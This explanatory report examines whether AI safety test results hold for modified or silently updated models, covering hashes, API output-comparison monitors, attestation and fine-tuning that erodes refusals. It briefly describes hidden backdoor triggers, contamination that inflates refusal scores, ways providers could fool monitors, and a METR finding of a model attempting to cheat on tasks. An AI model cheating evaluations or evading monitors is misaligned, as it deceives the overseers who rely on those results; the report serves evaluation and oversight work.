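# Evaluating AI model safety evidence when the model's modification history is undocumented

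## Why does a safety test depend on a model's history?

In a safety evaluation, evaluators give an AI model chosen inputs, score its outputs, and use the scores to predict how the model will behave once people use it. Developers publish the results when they release a model, and companies, auditors and regulators rely on them. But somebody has often changed the model between its evaluation and its use. They may have trained it further, compressed it, repackaged its files or uploaded a copy under another name, and many leave no public record. Without one, it is unclear how far the published results still apply to the model in use.

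Software security has an answer to a similar question. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that an audit of a device's firmware refers to a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents, so anyone can check whether their file is the one the auditor examined. They divide every safety claim into two assertions: that evaluators tested some configuration and found a certain property, and that the name people now use still refers to that configuration. A careful test supports only the first assertion.

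### What a released model consists of

A large language model is a program that continues text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its behaviour comes mainly from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. To be usable, a release also needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and a configuration file with the model's dimensions and settings. A conversational model also has a chat template, the text pattern that turns a conversation into the model's input. Some releases include an adapter, a small set of added weights that stores a later training change separately from the original weights. These adapters are often of a type called LoRA. Here, "artefact" means the exact set of all these files. Changing any of them makes a different artefact, even if the name on the download page stays the same.

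The chat template matters, even though it looks like the least important item on that list. Hugging Face, which runs the best-known public repository of open models, compares two chat models built on Mistral-7B in its guide *Chat templates*. One marks the user's turns with instruction tags and the other with speaker labels, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. The template is a separate text file, and according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, users can edit it directly. Someone can therefore change the input a model receives without changing its weights.

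People who use a model through a website or a programming interface are using the served system, which is the artefact plus a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator), filters, routing and the serving software. An operator makes a silent update when it changes any of these in a way that affects behaviour and does not publicly disclose the change.

### From first training to the user

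A model's modification history is everything that people did to it between its first training and its release, in order. Few histories are public in full. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one, for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 and 32 billion parameters (in effect, weights). Pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens produced a base model. The team then trained it on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to extend the length of text it could handle. For the 32-billion model, they ran the first of these two stages twice in parallel and merged the results, combining two sets of weights into one. Post-training followed, with supervised training on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement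 learning on tasks with checkable solutions. The team published the data and code for these stages, along with intermediate snapshots, which are saved versions of the model. Developers of "open-weight" models typically publish the final weights but not the training data and code.

After a model is released, other people modify it. They fine-tune it by training it further on additional data. They quantise it, storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory; going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the file to roughly a quarter of its size. They convert it to the format a particular program reads, upload it, and perhaps serve it to others. The model they started from is the parent and the result is a derivative, which can itself become a parent. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes derivatives that people upload, download, modify and upload again,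 with attribution and accountability weakening at every step. When many people modify a model in succession, any one of them also has an opportunity to introduce harmful behaviour, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

### What safety tests measure

In the simplest safety tests, evaluators send a model a list of harmful requests and report the refusal rate, the share that it declines. Capability tests measure whether the model has the knowledge or skill to help with, say, a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, regardless of whether it is inclined to.

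Propensity tests examine what a model would do if it had the means. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful, with an explicit warning against the harmful one. Calls to the safe tool returned errors, and the researchers then added pressure such as deadlines or scarce resources. OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini scored 15.8% on the benchmark's measure of harmful choices when the harmful tool's name signalled the harm. When the tool had a bland name but the same function and warnings, the score rose to 59.3%, so testing only the alarming names would have made the model look much safer.

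All of these tests sample a very small part of what a model could receive. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 inputs of just ten tokens, and real conversations run to thousands. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differs between response formats, such as multiple choice and open-ended answers, and that evaluators cannot predict the size of the gap from one format. Testers can get more relevant evidence by choosing inputs that resemble real use, as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) does, but they still have to extrapolate to all other inputs.

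### A company and a 4-bit copy

In a hypothetical case, a company downloads a 4-bit copy of a fine-tuned open model. An unknown uploader made the copy. Its model card, the page describing it in the repository, names the parent model but doesn't describe the fine-tuning data. The parent's developer did publish a safety report, which recorded 4 harmful replies to 400 prompts.

That is a rate of 1%. If the developer drew the 400 prompts at random from a wider pool of harmful requests, a standard 95% interval for the parent's true rate on that pool runs from about 0.3% to 2.5%. The interval accounts for chance in which prompts were drawn, but not for the effects of the fine-tuning or the compression, which the developer didn't test.

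The company's position is ordinary. Organisations may reuse fine-tuned models from public repositories without repeating the original safety training, and *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) sets out to measure this supply-chain risk. Choosing a popular model would not have helped much. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 376 had safety-specific fields, but download numbers had essentially no relation to how thorough the documentation was. Developers rarely disclosed in any standard way which other models had influenced theirs, for example through synthetic training data. Chae and colleagues call this a "hidden heritage problem", and it leaves downstream users unable to tell where a model's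 refusals came from.

### How missing records mislead

**The tested artefact may not be the released one.** Evaluators need a chain of custody, a checkable link from the artefact they tested to the one that people download or access. In the company's case, that link could already be broken at the parent model, if the developer ran the 400 prompts on an earlier snapshot than the one it uploaded. Comparing hashes would not link the quantised copy to the parent, because quantisation rewrites the weight files and the hashes would differ even if the uploader had changed nothing else. For hosted models, *Silent Updates* (2026) looked for a documented way for an outsider to confirm that a provider's interface serves the system described in its evaluation report, and found none at any provider in its sample.

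**A parent's results may not hold for its derivative.** This is true even when everybody agrees on which files are which. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes can weaken safety behaviour. In *SafeGene* (2026), average attack success across five model families rose from 32.21% to 39.91% after training on ordinary tasks. Some people weaken safety behaviour deliberately, and Casper and colleagues put the number of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards in the thousands. Others fine-tune models to be more cautious. Without the fine-tuning data, the company does not know whether the changes made the model more or less safe, so it cannot treat 1% as a lower or upper bound.

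**A test of the final model may mislead.** Suppose the unknown fine-tuning data contained the developer's 400 prompts, each with a polite refusal. The derivative might then score 0 out of 400, but this would be almost no evidence of how it would respond to a 401st prompt. Ettinger and colleagues describe similar contamination in tests of ability. When earlier training data include the test questions, meaningless rewards can raise scores as effectively as correct ones, and researchers working on models with undisclosed data would struggle to notice. A model may also have a trigger, an input condition under which it shows behaviour that it otherwise does not show, such as a rare phrase, a date or a certain kind of task. If no test prompt meets that condition, the test will not detect the behaviour.

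### Why not simply test the final artefact?

Someone at the company could fairly object that it has the files and can run its own 400 prompts, or 40,000, on the 4-bit copy with its own settings, so what happened to the weights last year no longer matters. The objection is partly correct, because a model's outputs depend on its files, its inputs and the way it runs. Two byte-identical models with different histories would behave identically under identical conditions.

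Measurement theory offers some support as well. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, calls direct evidence from the target setting a "replacement" when it makes an earlier, more ambitious inference unnecessary. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a law firm samples its own research requests and counts the defects that remain in the memos after lawyers review them. The firm can then set a policy for those requests without deciding whether the underlying model has general legal ability. By the same reasoning, a fresh test of the 4-bit copy would be much more useful to the company than the parent's result of 4 in 400.

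A safety test depends on a model's history because the company will also use the model on inputs that nobody tested. It has to predict the model's behavior on those inputs from the test results, which cannot determine which rule to use for the prediction. Reynolds takes this point from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits both the hypothesis that emeralds are green and the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green if examined before a certain date and otherwise blue. Likewise, 400 refusals fit "this model refuses harmful requests", "this model refuses harmful requests unless a certain phrase appears" and "this model refuses these 400 requests" equally well. A credible record that the fine-tuning data were recipes, with none of the test prompts among them, would make the last two hypotheses much less plausible. If a stranger fine-tuned the model on unknown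 data, the company has no such reason to discount them.

A model's history also affects what happens if someone modifies it again. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote earlier work by Jain and colleagues which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that are still there, and that a little more training can revive them. Removing dangerous material before pretraining seems to hold up better against later training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a finding that filtering biohazard text out of a model's pretraining data made it over ten times more resistant to learning those capabilities later than post-training methods did. So two models could do equally badly on a test of dangerous biology, one because it never saw the material and the other because later training suppressed it,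 and still pose different risks after another round of fine-tuning.

A model's history cannot replace testing, because records can be false and an innocent-looking dataset does not prove that no trigger exists. The strength of the objection depends on how the model is used. If the company gives the model only one kind of form and tests it on a large sample of those forms, the results require little extrapolation. But if the company opens the model to the public, most inputs will be unlike anything in the test.

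### Which conclusions a change reopens

Discarding every earlier result whenever someone changes a model would be wasteful. Reynolds argues that an update requires evaluators to reconsider only the inferences whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. To identify these inferences, an evaluator notes five things for each result: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period covered. The evaluator then compares each entry with the claim someone now wants to make.

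The fine-tuning and the quantisation both change the model, so the company needs new evidence for every claim about the model's outputs. It can still use the parent developer's 400 prompts, definition of a harmful reply and scoring procedure, provided that the prompts did not end up in the fine-tuning data. Renaming the model's folder would not require new evidence. If the company later adds an output filter, it will need new evidence for claims about what users will see, but the filter will not affect any test of the model alone.

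The rule saves work only when an evaluator has a full log of what changed and can retest a few links while keeping the rest. Without a log, the company cannot tell which links are safe to keep, so it needs a general retest instead of a partial one. Where a provider does not supply enough information to determine what changed, Reynolds recommends that the user accept a narrower or conditional authorisation.

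### Records that nobody made and records that somebody withholds

A model's history can be undocumented in two ways, which call for different responses. Sometimes no record exists, as when a hobbyist merges two models on a home computer, uploads the result and deletes the script. An evaluator can then at most reconstruct part of the history from the model itself. In other cases a record exists, but its owners keep it private for commercial or legal reasons, or because it would make them look bad. A customer can then make disclosure a condition of purchase, and a regulator may be able to compel it.

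Neumann and Singh (2026) observe in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each participant in a supply chain usually sees only the part they manage, so a model's complete history might exist in pieces, with no one holding all of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise lists limited information sharing between data providers, developers and hosting platforms among the obstacles to working out which risks matter most.

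The company's 4-bit copy probably involves both situations. Whoever fine-tuned the model must have had the training data and may still have it, so it is worth asking for. The uploader may never have recorded which program or settings produced the 4-bit files, and the company can't ask because nobody knows who the uploader is.

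## Is the tested model the one people use?

The company with the 4-bit copy holds the model's files, so it can compute their hashes, keep them unchanged and test them as often as it likes. Most users instead reach a model through a provider's website or API (a programming interface that takes in text and returns text), and they see only a model name and some replies. Before they can rely on a published safety test, they need to know whether the provider is serving the model that the evaluators tested.

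### What providers' documents establish

Researchers looked for an answer in providers' public documentation twice in 2026. *Silent Updates*, published in August by Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall, scored nine developers that run their own APIs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and seven companies that host models, such as Together AI and Replicate. A single rater used public documents and ordinary API access to answer 29 questions about each developer and a shorter set about each host. A co-author later checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not rescore the providers, so the study has no measure of how closely two raters would agree. When every developer scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for a counterexample before accepting the scores.

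Seven of the nine developers publish quantitative safety metrics, so the main problem is matching those results to the model people use. All nine put a version or date in their model names, but only Anthropic names a fixed snapshot as the one it evaluated, and Abraham and Bucknall count even that as partial. None of the nine lets an outsider check which model is answering. An API reply may include a model name, but the provider supplies it.

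GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the sample. OpenAI published a 40-page safety report, which it calls a system card, with scores for several variants, including gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Customers can request dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI did not say in the card which snapshot produced the scores. DeepSeek has offered deepseek-chat since May 2024 but has repeatedly replaced the model behind that name. Its own notes list ten releases in 19 months. Without a date, readers cannot tell which model a safety result for "deepseek-chat" describes.

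Hosting can introduce further differences between the tested model and the one people use. Together AI serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format and discloses this. Groq serves the same weights at an undisclosed precision, and precision can affect behaviour. Microsoft's Azure service turns on content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not have. Contract terms may hinder users who want to run their own comparison. Six of the nine developers either restrict benchmarking or ban competitive uses in terms broad enough to discourage it. Cohere, one of the two highest scorers for transparency, explicitly prohibits benchmarking.

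The scores cover only what outsiders can see. A developer with perfect internal records and a bare website would still score badly.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 13 providers: seven that develop models and six that host them. To pass, a provider had to publish a versioned identifier for the artefact it evaluated, show the served version's identifier through its API, and explain which changes in behaviour would lead it to retest or narrow its earlier claims. No provider did all of this in its public documentation.

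The researchers also ran four small probes of live systems. One examined replies that steer the user somewhere safer without refusing, which a simple refusal count would miss. Another compared several endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve a model) for DeepSeek V3. A third compared languages within a single deployment, and a fourth repeated queries under deterministic settings over 30 days. Behaviour could vary in every case. One unchanging model may well respond differently in Swahili and English, so the language probe is not evidence of a substitution. Differences between endpoints or days are more suggestive of one, but the researchers could not trace them to a cause because no public record tied the served system to a specific evaluated artefact.

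A forum post, *the name is not the model*, compares two serving routes for the same named model. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" directive that was not in the logged system prompt, while on the other route none did. The model may have invented the rule, or the host may have inserted a hidden prompt, and a caller cannot tell which. This is a single informal experiment, but it gives a reason not to infer a provider's configuration from the model's own explanations.

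### Which version the testers had

Even if a provider serves one fixed model from the day of release, outside evaluators may have tested an earlier version. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, is the standard example. The US and British governments' AI safety institutes tested it before release and reported that their version did not have all the mitigations planned for the public one (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). That version also had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output, which the testers partly worked around by changing prompts and adding ways to recover from errors.

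These differences could have pushed the results in opposite directions. A model without all its mitigations may be more willing to help with an attack, while one that has trouble using its tools is less able to. The tested version solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best reference model. The institutes warned that a version better suited to tool use might do better on many tests, and they made no claims about other versions. They gave exact API names for their reference models, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, but not for o1. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of advanced models, also tested an earlier snapshot of o1 rather than the released version.

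By 2026 some developers were more careful about this. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic stated in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it had run the evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including variants without safeguards. This is a reasonable way to estimate the model's worst-case capabilities, but it means a reader cannot assume that each of those figures measures the model Anthropic serves.

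Also in 2026, OpenAI gave METR access to the final snapshot of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version, which apparently lacked the usual safeguards. Testing both helps evaluators distinguish the model's capabilities from the effects of its safeguards. METR reached both versions through an API, so it too had to rely on OpenAI's statement about which weights it was testing. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR reports that this review was about confidentiality and did not change METR's conclusions. It also acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the exercise as formal oversight.

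The results were hard to interpret even with access to the right snapshot. METR estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider either figure robust.

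### Changes after release

A test of the released snapshot can still go out of date the following week. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe two examples from 2025 in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. The version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt on three occasions, which xAI blamed twice on rogue employees and once on a bad update. Faults in Anthropic's serving infrastructure degraded Claude's responses, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak, and went undetected for weeks. Anthropic later published an account of the faults, but its customers had no notice before then. A requirement to disclose changes would not have helped, because nobody had yet noticed the problem.

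Some other evidence for silent updates is weaker than it looks. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, gave 25 coding prompts to several Claude models through Anthropic's website, three to five times each. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, and they take this as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. But a model that chooses its words partly at random can write better or worse code from one day to the next without any such change, and they list ordinary randomness among the possible causes of observed drift.

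Chishti and colleagues also cite a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, and describe this as a fall "without any version change". That appears to be a mistake, because the study compared explicitly different versions, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. The study shows that two versions with similar names can behave very differently, which matters to anyone who uses an undated name, but it doesn't show a provider secretly changing a fixed version.

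### Checking files

When a model is available as files, it is easy to check whether it is exactly the one that was tested. Evaluators can publish the hashes of the files they tested, and anyone can then download the model, compute the hashes again and compare. Changing a single bit of a file gives a completely different hash, and with modern hash functions such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. The published list has to cover every file in the model. If it covers only the weights, somebody could replace the chat template and the hashes would still match.

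A hash does not show who published it. An attacker who can replace a file on a download page can often replace the hash printed next to it. Digital signatures address this. The developer signs the list of hashes with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the hashes of these exact files and that nobody has altered the files since.

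A signature on the model files does not prove that the model is safe, that the developer described its training honestly, or that anyone tested it. A developer can sign a model with a hidden trigger as easily as a harmless one, and anyone who steals the signing key can sign any file. To connect a safety test to the files, the evaluators must include the files' hashes in their own report and, ideally, sign it.

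The company in the hypothetical case can hash its 4-bit copy now and use the hash to confirm that future tests use the same copy. If the uploader had named the conversion program, its version and its settings, the company could also repeat the conversion from the fine-tuned model and compare the results, as long as the program produces the same output every time. But the uploader left no such record, and the company has no published hash to compare with its own. Statistical tests of descent may still link the copy to its parent, though they cannot show that the uploader changed only the precision.

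Hosts can offer something similar for models they serve. Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps old versions callable, so an evaluator can record the hash with the test results and request the same version months later. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other developer or host in their sample, and take Replicate as proof that the idea works in production. But the caller never sees the files and still depends on Replicate to run the requested version.

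### Comparing outputs through an API

Without files or a trustworthy hash, a user can only compare behaviour. One reply is not enough, since the same model can answer the same question in many ways. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares collections of replies using a two-sample test, a statistical method for deciding whether two sets of observations plausibly came from the same source.

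1. The tester chooses a fixed set of prompts. In the main experiments these were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, each 100 characters long, for the model to continue.
2. The tester runs a trusted copy of the released weights and collects an average of 10 continuations per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. The tester then collects the same number from the API under the same settings.
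3. For each pair of continuations of the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token. This count is the pair's similarity.
4. The tester adds the average similarity within the trusted sample to the average within the API sample, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the samples. Statisticians call the result the maximum mean discrepancy. If both samples come from the same distribution, it should be close to zero.
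5. To learn how large a value chance alone could produce, the tester can mix all the continuations together, split them at random into two groups and repeat the calculation many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value at least as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the API is serving something different.

An example shows why the calculation in step 4 works. Suppose replies are one token long, and the trusted model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, while the API gives each answer half the time. Two trusted replies match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two API replies match with probability 0.5, as do one trusted reply and one API reply. The discrepancy is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the API had also answered "yes" 80% of the time, all three probabilities would be 0.68 and the discrepancy would be zero.

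Gao and colleagues tried the test on five models, ranging in size from Mistral 7B to Llama-3.1 70B, after compressing them or adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The median power was 77.4%, so the test caught a typical alteration about three times in four. The test was much weaker when the only difference was between 32-bit and 16-bit weights. It also detected fine-tuning of Llama-3 8B more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is useful because an outsider rarely knows what a model was fine-tuned on.

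Many APIs return plain characters, not tokens, which makes comparisons harder. With only characters to compare, the test still detected every swap between models from different families. It did less well within the Llama family, with 75% power to distinguish Llama-3.1 8B from Llama-3.1 70B. A provider trying to save money has reason to make that swap, so one test that finds no swap should not reassure a customer much.

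In the summer of 2024 the researchers audited 31 endpoints at nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models. They allowed for either 32-bit or 16-bit weights, used a stricter 1% threshold, and flagged an endpoint only if it failed at least half of ten repeated tests. Eleven of the 31 failed, including all four at Perplexity and three of Amazon's. Replicate's endpoint for Llama-3 70B also failed, which illustrates that a host's own identifier, even a stable one, does not show that its deployment matches the developer's release. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed any optimisation that would alter a model's outputs. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers declare this interest and state that no audited company received the results before publication.

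The test detects that a model's outputs have changed, but a model that fails it is not necessarily less safe, or even worse at its tasks. On a set of programming tasks, the size of the discrepancy explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between providers. Somebody therefore has to find out separately whether a detected change matters.

### Monitoring at low cost

A single audit costs less than a dollar, but silent updates can happen at any hour, and the cost of hourly audits adds up. Later methods get more information from each request.

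Before a model chooses a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities, known as log-probabilities or logprobs. In the 2025 paper, Chauvin and colleagues send the prompt "x" several times, ask for a single token each time, and record the log-probabilities. They average each token's log-probability over the repeats, do the same for a later period, and take the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages. They use random reshuffling to estimate how large a difference chance would produce, as in the test on whole replies.

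The repeats are necessary because identical requests return slightly different values. Providers process requests in batches, and both the hardware and the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) had already compared log-probabilities for the same queries across computing environments.

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Their 2026 paper introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the output text. It works at temperature zero, or as close to it as the API allows. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses among tokens, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable one. For most prompts, one token is clearly more probable than the rest, so a slight change to the weights doesn't change the output. But for some prompts, two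 tokens are practically tied, and the model's choice depends on rounding errors and hardware noise. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model gives the same answer every time.

Chauvin and colleagues derive this from a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR² = (1/τ²) · hᵀ Jᵀ Σ J h

Here τ is the temperature, h is the direction of the weight change, J describes how strongly the token scores respond to the weights, and Σ describes the spread of the output distribution. As τ falls towards zero, 1/τ² grows without limit. If one token leads, Σ shrinks faster than 1/τ² grows, so the expression goes to zero and the change becomes almost undetectable. If two or more tokens tie for the lead, Σ does not shrink to zero, and the expression goes to infinity for almost every direction of change.

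The tester sends many random short prompts three times each and keeps the ones that produce more than one answer. The tester then samples each of these prompts 50 times as a baseline and later sends five of them three times each. Using several prompts helps limit false alarms. Three draws from an even two-way tie all agree a quarter of the time by chance, so a single prompt would often look as though its tie had broken even if the model had not changed.

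Both papers use a benchmark called TinyChange, which consists of small models with known, often tiny alterations, such as a few steps of fine-tuning. The measure is AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher change score to an altered model than to an unaltered one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1.

| Method | Models in the experiment | Average AUC | Cost per year of hourly checks |
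|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 5 models, 0.5 to 8 billion parameters | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | same 5 models | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | same 5 models | 0.670 | $146 |
| B3IT | 9 models, 0.5 to 9 billion parameters | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Model equality testing at temperature zero | same 9 models | 0.88 | $67 |

The costs are calculated at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The two experiments used different models and ranges of alterations, so it is safer to compare results within each experiment than between them. The table is also somewhat unfair to model equality testing, which its inventors built to check an API against released weights, not to detect a single step of fine-tuning.

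Adapters were harder to detect with every method in the 2025 experiment. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, 256 steps of LoRA training moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. But the benchmark deliberately used light training, and a typical adapter would probably be easier to detect.

Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints at 10 providers every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, where users might have expected the most stability, and none were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They counted only large and abrupt shifts because they had no independent record of what the providers had done. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

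Over 23 days, B3IT found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. One was clearly confirmed by an entry in Together AI's changelog, where the company reported redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Customers who kept using the old name were getting replies from a different model with about twice as many parameters. Together AI had announced the change, but a customer who never read the changelog would have had no other warning.

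### What output tests can miss

Monitoring compares a system with its own earlier behavior. To connect that comparison to a safety report, someone must record the baseline at the time of the safety test and through the same endpoint. For open-weight models, a tester can take the baseline from the released files instead. Outsiders don't have the files for closed models, so if the developer evaluated one snapshot and released another, monitoring that began on release day would show a stable system and miss the switch.

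The monitor can also miss changes to safety filters. Chauvin and colleagues argue that most realistic changes alter the weights or other parameters and should therefore show up in the first token. But a separate filter that blocks replies about explosives probably wouldn't affect the response to "x", so an operator could weaken or remove it without the monitor detecting the change. Tracking safety behaviour therefore requires sending prompts that activate the safeguards, which costs more and may break the provider's terms of use.

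Providers could also evade detection deliberately, by recognising the monitoring prompts and sending them to the original model, or by storing old log-probabilities and returning those. They can also obstruct monitoring less deliberately. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made single-token checks impossible there but not on OpenAI's own API.

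A provider might also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests, such as one in ten. To detect this, a test has to distinguish a few odd replies from the ordinary variation among honest providers, who run the same weights with different software and settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual replies that would be unlikely from the claimed model at any temperature. Its experiments used six substitute models and 26 honest endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the method's power to detect it was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings.

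The false-alarm rate on the honest endpoints was at most 6.9%. At 6.9%, twelve independent monthly audits of an honest provider would have about a 58% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so it would make sense to repeat a failed test before accusing the provider.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies model equality testing to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One service's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's versions on mathematics and science questions. A second method, which identifies models by their answers to special queries, gave broadly similar results. According to the paper, though, passing the test shows only that a service matched the official model on the sampled questions.

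Once a monitor detects an update, evaluators need to test the new version rather than assume the old safety result still holds. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* uses a proof and experiments to argue that tests of a model's visible responses cannot reliably show whether it will stay aligned after an update.

### Proofs and attestation

All of these tests treat the provider as a possible adversary. A provider that wants customers to trust it could instead supply evidence with each reply. In principle, the strongest evidence is a cryptographic proof that a particular set of weights produced a particular output, which can keep the weights secret. But these proofs are slow to produce. Gao and colleagues cite 2022 work in which proving one prediction by a small image classifier took 41 minutes. A later system for language models, zkLLM, needs several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters,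 according to Chauvin and colleagues. That is still far too slow for a busy service. Another system, TOPLOC, has considerably less overhead because it uses a more approximate kind of hash, but it also requires the provider's cooperation.

Hardware attestation replaces most of the mathematics with trust in a chip. Some server processors and graphics chips can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the software in that area and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer controls, and an outsider can check the signature. For a safety evaluation, the protected program would load and hash the weights, run an agreed set of tests, and produce a signed statement containing the scores and the hashes of the weights and tests. The provider could later also serve the model from a protected area and give customers a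 signed hash of the weights in use. If the two weight hashes matched, customers would know that the evaluators had tested the same weights, without the developer having to reveal them.

The guarantee covers only what the protected program measures. If the system prompt, the filters or the routing run elsewhere, the operator can change them and the signature will remain valid. To cover the served system, the provider would have to move all of those components inside the protected program and issue a new attestation after every change to them. Customers also have to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the chip. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections on such processors, sometimes by attaching equipment to the machine, which a provider could also do because it has physical access to its own machines. Attestation also cannot make up for a poor test. If the agreed prompts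 do not include the trigger for a hidden behaviour, the signed result will not reveal it.

None of the nine large developers that Abraham and Bucknall scored offers a public attestation mechanism, so their customers cannot yet use one to check a safety report.

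## How much can unrecorded fine-tuning change safety behaviour?

The company with the 4-bit copy cannot use hashes to determine how far a stranger's fine-tuning has moved the rate of harmful replies from the parent's 1%. In experiments, the effects of fine-tuning have ranged from a large loss of safety to a large gain. Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which researchers can afford to train many times.

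### Harmless data can weaken refusal

Training on harmful examples quickly and cheaply removes nearly all of a model's refusals. Lermen and Rogers-Smith did this to Mixtral-Instruct and to Llama 2-Chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports in its review of earlier work that the original models refused every unsafe instruction, while the fine-tuned versions refused about 1%.

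In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general instruction-and-answer datasets. The datasets contain nothing harmful, but both models gave more harmful responses on average after the training. Lyu and colleagues later found a similar decline in safety after training Llama-2-7b-Chat on school mathematics problems. These models are now old, but because of such results, a harmless training set no longer counts as proof that a derivative is as safe as its parent.

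Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning weakens refusal. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one account, in which refusal depends on a small subset of the directions in which the weights can change, and ordinary training overwrites it by accident. The paper also cites other researchers who found the weight changes for safety and for capability too entangled for this account to hold.

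### One recipe, different results

Fraser and colleagues tested how repeatable the effect is. They trained two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, with LoRA on 14,624 question-and-answer pairs from either Dolly or Alpaca. They ran each of the four combinations five times with different random seeds, which control chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. They saved a snapshot after each of five epochs (full passes through the data), for a total of 100 snapshots. A further experiment brought the total to 150.

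The snapshots were tested on 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that covers 44 kinds of risk. A separate model judged whether each reply fulfilled the request, and the harmfulness score is the share of requests fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this score substantially for both models on both datasets.

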